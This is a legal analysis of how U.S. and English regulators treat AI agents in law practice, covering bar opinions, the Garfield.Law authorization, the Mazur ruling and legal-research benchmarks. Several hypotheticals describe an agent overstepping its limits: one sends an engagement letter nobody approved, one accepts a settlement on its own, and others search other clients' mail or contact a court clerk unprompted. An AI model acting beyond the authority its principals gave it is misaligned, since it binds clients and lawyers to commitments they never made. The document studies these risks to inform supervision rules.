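The statute does not define "delegate" or mention AI agents. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) objected to the missing definition before the bill passed. According to Carolino, Holland & Knight thinks AI may still assist with research, drafting and discovery review as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment. The bar's guidance suggests a workable test for agents, under which a lawyer delegates if she lets one make legal determinations or act for a client without meaningful supervision, though a court could adopt a stricter test.

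The statute looks stricter than the bar's texts in two respects. Its limit on entering confidential information has no exception for client consent, while the guidance and Rule 1.6 both have one. Its duty to take reasonable steps also lacks Rule 1.1's threshold of gross negligence or repeated failure. A single careless failure to check an agent's work could therefore violate the statute without violating the competence rule.

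### The critics' case

Joe Stephens (2026) notes in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that the draft comments never use the term "agentic AI", although the court had asked the bar to consider it. He argues that a duty to verify "output" works badly for agents. If the duty covers only the final product, the lawyer may miss errors in earlier steps, but if it covers every step, she has to redo the work and gains nothing from the agent. Stephens works for Steno, which sells technology to lawyers, so he has a commercial interest in lenient rules.

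The arithmetic supports him on the second reading. If an agent takes 300 steps to draft a motion and the partner spends two minutes reviewing each step, she needs ten hours, which might be enough time to write the motion herself.

Stephens also predicts that firms working in several states would adopt California's standard everywhere, because a single configuration is cheaper. Alternatively, he thinks lawyers may ignore the rules, and some may face discipline when unsupervised agents mishandle client data.

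His article appeared in July but criticizes the verification duty that the committee had dropped in June. The revision answers part of his complaint, since professional judgment does not require checking every step. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026), a partner at a large law firm writing in a personal capacity, supports most of the draft. But he warns that the revision creates a similar problem, because a duty over "all aspects" could be read to include technical operations that no lawyer can inspect.

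Morris would limit the duty to *material* aspects, including an agent's recommendations, decisions and actions. The amount of review would depend on factors such as the agent's autonomy, what it can access, whether its results go outside the firm and how much harm an error could do. A separate addition to the comment on Rule 5.1 would suggest that firms require a lawyer's approval before important filings, advice and outside messages.

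These changes would put the guidance's principle on autonomy into the official comments, where the court had asked the bar to consider addressing agents. One weakness is that a lawyer can't tell which of 300 steps were material without looking at them. She could instead decide beforehand which kinds of step need attention. For example, she might approve every outgoing message and read a random sample of the documents the agent rejected, since a mistaken rejection wouldn't be visible in the final draft.

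Some commentary supports the bar's approach. Ambrogi thinks the comments on competence and supervision already cover agents implicitly. Mohebbi and Brewer write that existing rules suffice until AI raises issues the rules don't adequately address, and accept that amendments beyond the comments may then be necessary. Morris also prefers general duties to a standalone rule based on a definition that could soon be obsolete. But an official comment with no specific guidance on agents gives a disciplinary judge little help in deciding how much supervision was enough.

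The workload objection also applies to this guidance. It makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", which taken literally includes every choice an agent makes. Elsewhere the committee refers to outputs "used in providing legal services", which is narrower and easier to apply. Under that phrase, a search that the agent ran and abandoned would not need separate approval.

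### The Brandt instruction, step by step

Suppose the partner defending Brandt is licensed in California and has a business account whose terms protect confidentiality. Her agent is again answering the buyer's discovery request and drafting the motion, with the same access. The table applies the guidance's general wording to the agent's acts, which the guidance does not specifically address.

| What the agent does | Result | What the partner must do |
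|---|---|---|
| Opens and searches the Brandt folder | Allowed | Limit access to this matter and examine the vendor's terms |
| Searches her entire mailbox, including other clients' messages | Barred | Restrict the search to Brandt correspondence |
| Runs general legal searches in the research database | Allowed | Keep client information out of the queries |
| Decides which documents are privileged and drafts the log | Allowed with review | Check the agent's decisions before relying on them |
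| Emails the discovery answers to the buyer's lawyers on its own | Barred | Review the answers and documents, then approve sending them |
| Chooses arguments and drafts the motion | Allowed with review | Decide the strategy and verify every citation |
| Files the motion on its own | Barred | Read and approve the motion before the agent transmits it |
| Emails the judge's clerk on its own to request a new hearing date | Barred | Write the message, or approve the agent's draft |
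| Drafts settlement advice for the chief executive | Allowed with review | Approve the advice before it goes out |

The mailbox entry is the least certain because the guidance requires lawyers to limit access but doesn't specify how much. A partner with a good reason to search more widely might satisfy the requirement with other controls. For the motion, the guidance requires her to review the filing itself, including its analysis and citations, not just a summary.

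The partner may have departed from the guidance before her agent sends anything. The guidance tells lawyers not to deploy an agent in a way that permits it to transmit anything externally without review, and hers can send email from her mailbox. She should disable that ability or set the software to wait for her approval before sending.

From January, SB 574 will also require her to tell the court that she used generative AI for the motion. The new rule on personally verified citations refers to papers filed in "any court", but it is part of California's procedural code and probably does not govern motions in federal court. The duties to protect information, verify output and disclose AI use are in the statute on lawyers' professional duties, so they should apply to her in both state and federal court.

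## Oregon's and Florida's opinions on agents that deal with clients and opponents

California's guidance tells lawyers not to let an agent contact outsiders without review, but it doesn't discuss the consequences if one does. The Oregon State Bar discussed some of them in February 2026, using the example of an agent that signs up a client by itself. Florida's bar is considering an opinion that would also keep agents from dealing with opponents, and New York City's bar has addressed AI that records conversations.

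### An engagement letter nobody approved

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) covers software that law firms use for marketing and client intake. The bar concluded that lawyers may use it, with qualifications. It considered chatbots that run AI agents riskier than other chatbots because they can act without a prompt.

In the bar's example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal "engage a person to become a client". The agent creates several smaller agents. One gathers information about the person, another drafts an engagement letter (which sets out the terms on which a lawyer will act), and a third enters the details in the firm's client-management system. One of them may then send the letter without consulting the lawyer, because sending it advances the goal. The recipient could reasonably conclude that he has a lawyer.

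Suppose the firm defending Brandt Pumps practices in Oregon and runs this kind of agent on its website. One night a second grower, whose crop also failed, tells the agent that he wants to sue Brandt and admits that he ran his pumps for two weeks after a warning light came on. The agent asks about his losses and emails him an engagement letter, which he signs and returns before anyone at the firm is awake.

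In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes. The bar cites *In re Weidner*, a 1990 decision in which the state's supreme court required objective facts to support that belief, so a visitor's hope alone would not be enough. An engagement letter from the firm would be very strong objective evidence. *Weidner* also considers what the lawyer knew or should have known, but if a firm lets its software send engagement letters, it seems a weak defense to say that no lawyer knew about this one.

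If the grower is a client, the firm owes him competence, diligence and communication, including attention to the deadline for his lawsuit. The firm would also be representing both sides of the same dispute, which the conduct rules forbid once the dispute is in court, even with consent. Dropping the grower might not allow the firm to keep representing Brandt, because the grower would then be a former client whose secrets bear directly on the case.

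The letter may bind the firm in other ways too. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, points out that the Oregon opinion does not address contract or consumer law. If the agent quoted a fee of 20% of any damages, the grower might hold the firm to it.

### When the visitor never becomes a client

The firm would still have a problem if the agent had taken the grower's story and sent nothing. Oregon's Rule 1.18 protects prospective clients, meaning people who consult a lawyer about possibly hiring one. The firm may use or reveal what the grower said only where it could do so with a former client's information. Brandt's partner therefore can't use the grower's admission about the warning light, although it would help her defense. For the same reason, the intake agent should not share memory with the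 agent that drafts her motions.

Under the same rule, a lawyer who has received "disqualifying information", broadly information that could significantly harm the prospective client, may not act against him in the same or a related matter, and her whole firm can be disqualified too. The firm can avoid disqualification by screening her off, but only if she took reasonable steps to avoid learning more than she needed to decide whether to take the case. An agent that keeps asking about damages and warning lights is likely to collect far more than that.

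Once lawyers learn enough about a visitor, the Oregon State Bar tells them to enter him promptly in their conflict-checking system. That would be too late for Brandt's firm. It would be safer for the agent to ask first for the names of everyone involved, compare them with the firm's client list, and stop if it found Brandt.

An intake agent can also mislead people. Rule 7.1 forbids false or misleading statements about a lawyer's services, such as a claim to the grower that the firm has won many pump cases for farmers when it only defends manufacturers. Oregon notes that the Florida and New York City bars have warned that a chatbot may mislead people simply by not identifying itself as a chatbot.

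Rule 7.3(a) forbids lawyers from soliciting people they know or should know are in no state to exercise reasonable judgment about hiring a lawyer. A receptionist might notice that a caller is drunk or newly bereaved, but software might not. The risk is greater if the agent sends follow-up messages to people who have left the website.

### What Oregon requires and what it calls prudent

Oregon's bar asks for many safeguards but uses words of quite different strength.

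| Safeguard | Oregon's wording |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable steps to understand the chatbot before using it | A condition of using it |
| Confirm that information in the chatbot is reasonably secure | "Must" |
| Ensure that outside vendors are competent and protect confidentiality | "Must" |
| Take reasonable measures to prevent improper statements | An "obligation" |
| Look into the software and companies the vendor relies on | "Should" |
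| Review all the chatbot's communications and correct misstatements | "Should" |
| Give visitors clear disclaimers | "Important" |
| Interview each prospective client before going ahead | "Important" |
| Have a responsible lawyer notified automatically and able to review promptly | "Prudent" |
| Require a lawyer's approval for autonomous actions | "Prudent" |

The inquiry into suppliers matters because a chatbot vendor may build its product on other companies' software. The chatbot could send the grower's story to a model provider and a text-messaging service that the vendor's privacy policy doesn't cover.

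The bar is not quite consistent about reviewing interactions after they happen. It says only that it is prudent for a lawyer to be able to review an interaction promptly, but elsewhere it wants lawyers to review every communication. A footnote allows trained staff to do the prompt review, checking whether a lawyer-client relationship has formed, whether other duties have arisen, and whether the firm should proceed or tell the visitor that it won't represent them.

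Approval is the only safeguard in the table that would certainly have stopped the grower's letter. With notification, the partner would have learned about it the next morning. A disclaimer on the website would have helped somewhat, but a later letter offering to represent him would probably outweigh it. The bar had a reason for its mild wording, since Rule 5.3 requires only reasonable efforts, and a lawyer hardly needs to approve each action of a chatbot that can only take a name and phone number. But it is hard to see how anything less than approval would be reasonable for an agent that can send engagement letters.

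According to NWSidebar, Oregon applies Rule 5.3 to the company that supplies the chatbot and doesn't treat the agent itself as an assistant. That is true of most of the opinion, but the bar also cites its members' duties under Rule 5.3 when it recommends that they approve an agent's actions. That recommendation concerns the agent's work, since a vendor doesn't decide whether a particular letter goes out. The distinction would matter to a firm that built its own agent and had no chatbot vendor to supervise.

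### Florida's proposed opinion

Florida's draft also covers work against an opponent. Robert reported on December 3, 2026, that under the draft, AI agents should never take depositions (question witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) had already set similar limits on what lawyers may delegate to generative AI.

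The ban on agents taking depositions does not clearly cover software that helps the person asking the questions. An agent could follow a live transcript and suggest to Brandt's partner that the witness has just contradicted an earlier email. She would still choose whether to raise it, so she would presumably be taking the deposition herself. That would be much harder to argue if she read out whatever appeared on her screen.

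The draft also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should warn clients that prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside AI provider may not be privileged, which was an issue in Heppner.

On December 3 the document was still a proposal. The bar's Board Review Committee on Professional Ethics was due to vote on it the following week, and if the committee approved it, the Board of Governors would probably hold a final vote in the spring. Even if the board adopts the opinion, it will be advisory. The bar followed a similar process for its earlier AI opinion. Florida Bar's *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers’ use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* invited comments from members before the board met on January 19, 2024, the date on the final opinion.

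Robert quotes a passage from the draft about an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. With broad access, the agent could assign other agents to read her email, notify people of meetings, draft agendas, and "record and transcribe meetings". Of these tasks, New York City's bar has given the most detailed advice on recording.

### Consent to a recording

In Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer needs the client's consent before an AI tool records their conversation, even though New York law lets one participant record a call without telling the others. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) explains that the committee relied on the rule against dishonesty and deceit. Clients expect a lawyer to take notes, but they may speak differently if they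 know a machine is recording every word.

Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a legal software company's summary, reports that the committee refused to treat an AI summary as just a better set of notes, because the tool first makes a recording and a transcript. The committee took the same view of tools that delete the recording afterwards. A lawyer can get consent for each call or, if she records routinely, through the engagement letter. She should also learn how to switch off any default recording in her meeting software. This matters more if an agent controls her calendar, because it could start recording before she has asked anyone for consent.

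New York requires only one party's consent to record a call, but The Law for Lawyers Today counts 11 states, including California and Illinois, where everyone on the call must consent. Some tools also create a "voiceprint" to tell speakers apart, and Illinois requires written notice and consent for voiceprints.

The committee requires lawyers to review transcripts and summaries for accuracy, and Ezel advises doing so while memories are fresh. Someone also has to decide how long to keep a transcript. It can help a client who later needs to prove what advice he received, but it can also preserve a careless remark that an opponent may obtain in discovery. Doug Raymond, a corporate lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, wants board minutes to be accurate but also to emphasize what the board would like emphasized, which a word-for-word transcript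 doesn't do. 2Civility, a website on professionalism for Illinois lawyers, raises the concern that lawyers on a recorded call will be less willing to admit weaknesses in a case. Brandt's partner, for example, might hesitate to put the odds of losing at 60%.

Firms can limit the danger by deleting transcripts on a schedule, but a party that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant material.

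Clients may record too, and the lawyers' rule against secret recording doesn't bind them. The committee advised a lawyer who knows that a client is recording with AI to explain the disadvantages. It also suggested asking the client not to record, or agreeing in the engagement letter that the client's AI records won't count against the lawyer unless she promptly gets a chance to review them. Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues (2026), in *Attorney Professionalism Forum*, offer a sample clause under which neither side records without advance consent or relies on an AI transcript or summary until both have checked it. They add that a New York lawyer may ban client recordings in the engagement letter. The ban must not mislead the client about when the lawyer may withdraw, or make him irrevocably consent in advance to her withdrawal if he breaks it.

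The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026), issued on August 5, covers conversations with non-clients. According to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*, lawyers who have permission may use AI to record, transcribe and summarize these conversations, but the association's committee warned that doing so may still be unwise.

The federal discovery rules are one reason for caution. If Brandt's partner interviews a former mechanic and takes notes, the notes are her work product. But if her agent records the interview with his permission, the recording is the mechanic's own statement. Under Rule 26(b)(3)(C), he can get a copy by asking for it, and the rule doesn't stop him from giving it to the buyer.

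### Clerical acts and acts of judgment

Applying Florida's limits requires knowing which tasks call for a lawyer's judgment. A useful test is whether the act will bind the client or lead someone to rely on it as legal advice. Difficulty is a poor guide, because a one-word email can end a lawsuit and an AI agent can now do some hard legal analysis.

*Proposing a meeting date.* Brandt's partner asks her agent to find a time to talk to the buyer's lawyers. Comparing calendars and offering Thursday at three is clerical work that secretaries have always done. But if the agent explained that the partner is busy on Wednesday with another client's merger, it would breach her duty of confidentiality. It could also affect Brandt's case by offering a deposition date after the court's discovery deadline, or by agreeing to give the buyer two more weeks to produce documents. The partner could let the agent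 offer free times from her calendar without asking her, as long as it gives no reasons and can't change a deadline.

A visitor to the firm's website will probably ask its chatbot sooner or later, "Do I have a case?" General information, such as how long people usually have to sue over a defective product, is fairly safe if it is accurate. Telling the visitor that his own claim looks strong is legal advice. The Florida Bar's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) describe an adviser's work as giving a client "an informed understanding" of his legal rights. Oregon warns that a chatbot that tries to give legal advice could involve the lawyer in the unauthorized practice of law.

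Telling someone they have no case can be just as risky. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), a Minnesota lawyer told a woman that he didn't think she had a case over her husband's medical treatment. She relied on his answer and missed the deadline to sue. The state's supreme court upheld a malpractice verdict of about $650,000, although she had never paid or formally hired him. An agent that gave the same answer on a law firm's website could expose the firm to a similar claim.

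The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 506, which NWSidebar compares with Oregon's, suggests what an agent could do instead. The opinion allows trained human staff to collect basic facts, run an initial conflict check, answer general questions about fees and obtain a signature on the fee agreement, provided that the prospective client can always talk to a lawyer. An agent could tell the grower that it can't assess his claim, that deadlines may apply, and that a lawyer will call him, and the firm would then have to make sure that a lawyer called.

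*Accepting a settlement within the client's limits.* Brandt's chief executive authorizes the partner to settle for up to $400,000. The buyer's lawyer emails an offer to take $385,000, and the agent that monitors the partner's mailbox replies that Brandt accepts.

One could reasonably argue that this is clerical, because comparing $385,000 with $400,000 takes no legal skill. Under the conduct rules, the decision to settle belongs to the client, who has already made it. Under the ABA's comment on communication, a client can also authorize a lawyer in advance to accept an offer.

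But the chief executive set a ceiling, and a good negotiator would try to pay less. The Florida Bar describes the job as seeking "a result advantageous to the client", and an agent that accepts the first figure under the limit isn't doing that. The buyer's email may also ask Brandt to admit fault or to leave next season's losses open, and the executive's limit doesn't cover either term. New evidence since he set the limit might have made even $385,000 too much.

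Brandt might be unable to undo the mistake. The email came from the partner's account, and courts often enforce settlements made by email. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract for a party even if no person reviewed what it did. Brandt would be arguing over whether the agent had authority to settle instead of negotiating a lower price.

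Florida's proposed ban on negotiating claims would almost certainly cover the agent's reply. The ban would be a small burden here, because the agent could still compare the offer with the limit, list any unusual terms and draft an acceptance for the partner to send. It would be a greater burden on a company that settles thousands of small claims on a standard form at fixed prices. Its lawyer exercises her judgment when she writes the form and sets the prices with the company, so approving each acceptance may add only delay. The bar could reasonably exempt such claims, as long as the agent passed any offer with a changed term to a lawyer.

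## Garfield and Mazur, two English decisions on delegated legal work

Requiring a lawyer to approve every step is most expensive when claims are small and similar. Two English decisions concern this kind of work. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and most law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Mazur* that solicitors may delegate litigation tasks to unqualified staff if they supervise the work and stay responsible for it.

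### How Garfield pursues a debt

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The idea came from Young's brother-in-law, a plumber whose customers sometimes didn't pay. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield's system would handle a claim like the plumber's.

The plumber uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks for problems such as a missed deadline for suing, advises him whether he has a claim, and searches the public register of companies for signs that the customer is insolvent. The plumber then chooses between a polite reminder for £2 and a formal letter before court action for £7.50. He reviews the facts in the letter before Garfield sends it. The letter discloses that Garfield is an AI system.

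If the customer replies, Garfield asks the plumber for any information it needs to assess the reply, then drafts a response. It can also start a court case. The claim form and its particulars cost £50, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*. If the customer ignores the claim, Garfield can apply for default judgment. If the customer defends it, Garfield responds to the defense and prepares the bundle of documents for trial and a skeleton argument, a written outline of the case.

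Garfield can't propose case law. The SRA confirms this limit in its statement and presents it as part of how the firm manages the risk of hallucination. It is unclear whether the SRA demanded the limit or Young had already designed the system that way. The limit should prevent the invented cases that have led to most of the sanctions against lawyers, but the model could still misread a contract or misstate what the customer agreed to. Disputes over small invoices mostly depend on facts like these, so the plumber probably loses little by having no case law.

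### Who approves and who checks

The SRA describes Garfield as "not autonomous", because it takes a step only when the client has approved it. The client's approval is a useful check on the facts. A plumber, for example, knows what he charged and when he did the work, but he can't easily tell whether Garfield has calculated the deadline for suing correctly.

For legal errors, the SRA relies on the firm's solicitors. It says that named regulated solicitors are responsible "for all the system outputs and for anything that goes wrong", though its statement doesn't name them. The firm must also carry insurance. Before authorizing Garfield, the SRA asked how the firm would check quality, protect client information and avoid conflicts of interest. The authorization process took eight months. At launch, Garfield had about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister.

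The SRA required closer oversight of claims in the first phase. Young told Legal Futures that he was watching every document the system generated and that, once he was confident in them, he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach". The SRA didn't mention sampling in its statement, so sampling was Young's plan, not a published condition of the license.

Young had apparently not completed the move a year later. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he said a lawyer still checked documents made with a language model before they went out. A conventional rule-based program has overall control of the model, and Young said lawyers rarely had to change anything. He thought that having a person check Garfield's work might soon do more harm than good. He may be right, but an inattentive reviewer would also change very little, and Garfield doesn't appear to have published an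 error rate that could settle the matter.

### Garfield's first trial and the firms that followed

Garfield won its first trial in June 2026, for a freelance human resources consultant who was owed £7,000 in fees. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Garfield prepared the witness statements, the disclosure of documents and the trial bundle. Andersen's *AI-tjänst bakom historisk domstolstvist* (2026) notes that a human barrister argued the case in court. The opponent had both a solicitor and a barrister, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026).

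Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, puts the client's cost at less than $1,000, presumably in Australian dollars, and reports that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. That is hard to reconcile with what Young had said two months earlier. Perhaps a lawyer read the documents without running the case. If nobody read them, the firm had already given up its main check on legal errors in at least one defended case. The win is weak evidence of the work's quality, since the consultant may have had a good claim.

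The SRA authorized a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. It works in immigration law and charges £149 for a report on whether someone qualifies for a visa or citizenship. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that LawFairy uses no generative AI. Its founder, Raj Panasar, coded the immigration rules as fixed decision paths, so the same facts always produce the same result. He says that after thousands of tests the system needs no ongoing supervision. His claim is more plausible for fixed rules than for a language model, but someone still has to notice when the law changes. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system may also miss that a case falls under an exception its rules don't cover.

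Other businesses have received narrower permission. The SRA's *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* mentions a two-year waiver that lets solicitors at a company called Valla do AI-assisted claims work. No other country had authorized firms in this way by April 2026, according to Thomas.

### Mazur in the High Court

*Mazur* also began as a claim for an unpaid bill, which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys said Mrs. Mazur and Mr. Stuart owed. It used another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to bring the claim online. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) explains that Peter Middleton, who had no certificate to practice as a solicitor, signed the particulars of the claim. Mazur and Stuart objected that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

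The Legal Services Act 2007 allows only authorized people to "carry on the conduct of litigation". Anyone else who does this commits a crime and a contempt of court, unless they didn't know and couldn't reasonably have known that they were committing an offence. In 2025 Mr. Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that an unauthorized employee could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. The SRA and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, had both argued for that distinction. The ruling threatened many firms whose paralegals ran routine cases from start to finish.

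Mazur also raised doubts about using AI in litigation. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* reports that in November 2025 the Law Society considered it "unresolved" whether AI could lawfully make key decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person made them. Garfield said it had no concerns, because its technology wasn't conducting litigation.

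### The Court of Appeal on delegation

The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), a professional body for lawyers who mostly qualify through work, appealed although it had not been a party to the case. On March 31, 2026, three Court of Appeal judges overturned Sheldon's ruling. Sir Colin Birss wrote the judgment. According to the official summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the court read the "conduct of litigation" in the Act to mean the tasks, and to "carry on" that conduct to mean directing, controlling and taking responsibility for them. A paralegal who issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf is therefore performing a task, while the solicitor carries on the litigation.

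The judges thought Parliament had not meant to end a practice of delegation that courts had recognized since at least 1883. A solicitor who delegates remains formally responsible for each task and must still maintain proper standards, act in the client's best interests and respect the court.

How closely the solicitor must supervise depends on the work. Sometimes she must approve a step in advance. In routine work, it may be enough to hold regular meetings and sample the staff's work. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Unpicking the Mazur muddle* (2026), the SRA and the Law Society had argued that a solicitor must specifically approve each act. The court rejected this argument and left the details of supervision to the regulators.

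Lady Justice Andrews reduced the issue to whether the unauthorized person is genuinely acting on behalf of the authorized one, as Lester Aldridge's *Court of Appeal clarifies supervised delegation in the conduct of litigation* explains. If a solicitor only lends her name to a case that a paralegal controls, the paralegal still commits the offense. Nobody appealed further, so the decision stands. Coupland (2026), in *Mazur*, calls it a chance for the profession to reflect.

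### Whether Mazur covers AI

The court's summary doesn't mention AI. The SRA rewrote its guidance, *Effective supervision*, in June 2026 to reflect the ruling, but it has only a short section on AI. Under it, firms must ensure that AI output receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorized individual must keep ultimate responsibility. The SRA doesn't say whether checking only a sample of the output counts as appropriate review.

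Other parts of the guidance fit a system like Garfield quite well, although the SRA wrote them about people. A solicitor can direct a case by giving instructions, or by designing a standard process that refers unusual problems to her. Garfield's rule-based program is such a process. If its solicitors set the rules, monitor the results and step in when something unusual comes up, they have a good argument that they are carrying on the litigation. The argument would be much weaker for a solicitor who didn't understand the system or never looked at its work.

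Under *Mazur*, the client's approval cannot replace the solicitor's control. The court distinguished earlier cases in which litigants without lawyers had handed their lawsuits to unauthorized helpers. People without lawyers may run their own cases but have no right to delegate them. A plumber who told a general-purpose AI agent to sue his customer, with no law firm involved, could not rely on *Mazur*. A judge would have to decide whether the company behind the agent had taken responsibility for the litigation or only supplied a tool.

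Much of Garfield's work may not need authorization. The parties to the appeal broadly agreed that pre-lawsuit work, legal advice and letters to the opponent are unlikely to count as conducting litigation. On that view, issuing the claim would count, but sending reminders and letters before action would not. The judges heard no real argument on this list, so a later court could revise it.

### Examining the system before it starts work

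The American opinions mostly leave lawyers to assess an AI tool themselves and to review whatever they file with its help. The SRA instead examined Garfield's product, people and risks before authorizing it. The UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* says the regulator also agreed arrangements for monitoring how the system worked after authorization.

A regulator with eight months can ask questions that a small firm could never get a vendor to answer. It can also look for categories of error that the design could remove, which is more reliable than asking thousands of lawyers to catch them one at a time. Regulatory review also makes cheap services possible. If a solicitor whose time costs £200 an hour spent ten minutes checking a £7.50 letter, the check would cost about £33. Young argues that debtors benefit too, because they receive properly presented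 claims where they might otherwise face a creditor with no lawyer.

The method suits Garfield because Garfield follows a known series of steps. The agent Brandt Pumps' lawyer uses can search, write and send almost anything, so a regulator could test only a small part of what it might do. An already authorized English firm ordinarily needs no new approval to use such an agent. For those firms the SRA relies, much as American regulators do, on lawyers checking their work and on discipline when they don't. According to VinciWorks' *Is SRA's AI warning a wake-up call for UK law firms?*, the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026 and issued a warning notice that August.

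An approval can also go out of date, because a new language model might handle the same contract differently from the model the SRA examined. The SRA has promised to watch Garfield closely, but neither its statement nor the government's case study specifies what the firm must report or whether a change of model needs fresh approval.

### Errors that a sample misses

The SRA accepts in its guidance that a supervisor may need to see only a small sample of low-risk, standardized work. The sample must include work that the staff have not asked her to look at. For high-risk work, she may need some awareness of every file. In the SRA's fictional example, paralegals use a template to write advice letters to people buying homes from a developer. The developer changes its leases, nobody updates the template, and the partner never samples the letters. The firm gives wrong advice for more than five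 years and is fined £15,000.

Software is likely to fail in the same way, by repeating one fault in every similar case. Sampling would probably have exposed the bad template quickly if the partner had read the leases as well as the letters. Sampling works less well for a fault that affects few cases. Suppose Garfield handled 1,000 claims a month and made the same mistake in ten of them, and a solicitor checked 50 at random each month. She would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten in the first month. Over six months, her chance of missing the fault every time would fall to about 5%, but by then it would have affected about 60 clients.

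Other people might catch some of the mistakes she missed. The client can correct the facts. A debtor will object to being charged too much but has no reason to point out that the plumber forgot to claim interest. A judge will examine a claim that reaches trial, but courts usually enter default judgment for a fixed sum without considering the merits.

Errors are hardest to find when they stop a claim from being made. If Garfield wrongly told the plumber that he was too late to sue, he would write off the debt, as he did before. There would be no letter for a solicitor to sample, and no opponent or judge to notice the mistake. A sound sampling plan would therefore include people the system turned away.

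Lund questions whether complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment. Garfield's clients at least have a regulated firm to complain about and an insurer that may pay, but they have to learn of the mistake first, and few are likely to pay another lawyer to look for one over a debt of a few hundred pounds. Once a solicitor finds a fault, though, the firm should be able to search its records for every claim with the same feature and tell those clients. That would take far longer if a dozen paralegals had written the letters by hand.

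## Tests of legal AI and of the lawyers who check it

Sampling plans, approval steps and signature rules rely on a lawyer to catch enough of an AI's mistakes. Whether she does depends on how many there are and how easy they are to notice. Researchers have often counted the mistakes but have rarely tested how many of them lawyers notice.

### Research tools since 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Stanford, ran the best-known early test. In *Hallucination-Free?*, they put 202 legal queries to three commercial research products and to GPT-4. They registered the queries in advance, so they could not choose the ones that made the tools look bad. The commercial products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the model the documents it finds. LexisNexis had advertised its product as delivering "100% hallucination-free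 linked legal citations".

The three products gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of them.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. On a trial question outside the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that described the old standard and had not been overruled, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

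Those rates are out of date because the products have changed. They also were not typical of ordinary research, because the test queries included deliberate traps, such as 22 that rested on a false premise.

By July 2025, AI products could outscore lawyers on some research questions. *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared four products with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Large law firms supplied the 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The products averaged 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers came from one firm and probably lost marks because their short answers omitted parts of the reference answer. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which may have raised the AI average. Even so, the study is a reminder that lawyers' own research also contains errors.

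Newer tests are harder and count nearly right answers as failures. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions written by practicing attorneys and gave them tools for searching the web and case law. An answer passed only if it met every requirement on the attorneys' checklist and its cited links led to the right authorities. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, although it earned about 85% of the available partial credit.

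In about 41% of failures across all the models, the answer lacked an element to which the attorneys had given the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. The models passed 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, often conflicting ones, and 29.9% of the rest. Making more tool calls didn't reliably improve results. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 calls per question and passed 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. A lawyer therefore can't infer from a long log of searches that the research was thorough.

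Scores have risen since. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the live leaderboard for the same test, with 55.77%, or 116 of the 208 questions in the test set. Three other models were one question behind, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75%. Results varied widely by field, averaging 48.8% across all models in health law and 15.9% in family law. A lawyer who has learned to trust a tool in one field therefore has little reason to trust it equally in another.

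An AI model grades these answers. Drozdov and colleagues compared its grades with those of three attorneys on a sample. The model agreed with the attorneys' majority view on 87% of checklist items, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83%. Competent lawyers would probably disagree about some of the recorded failures.

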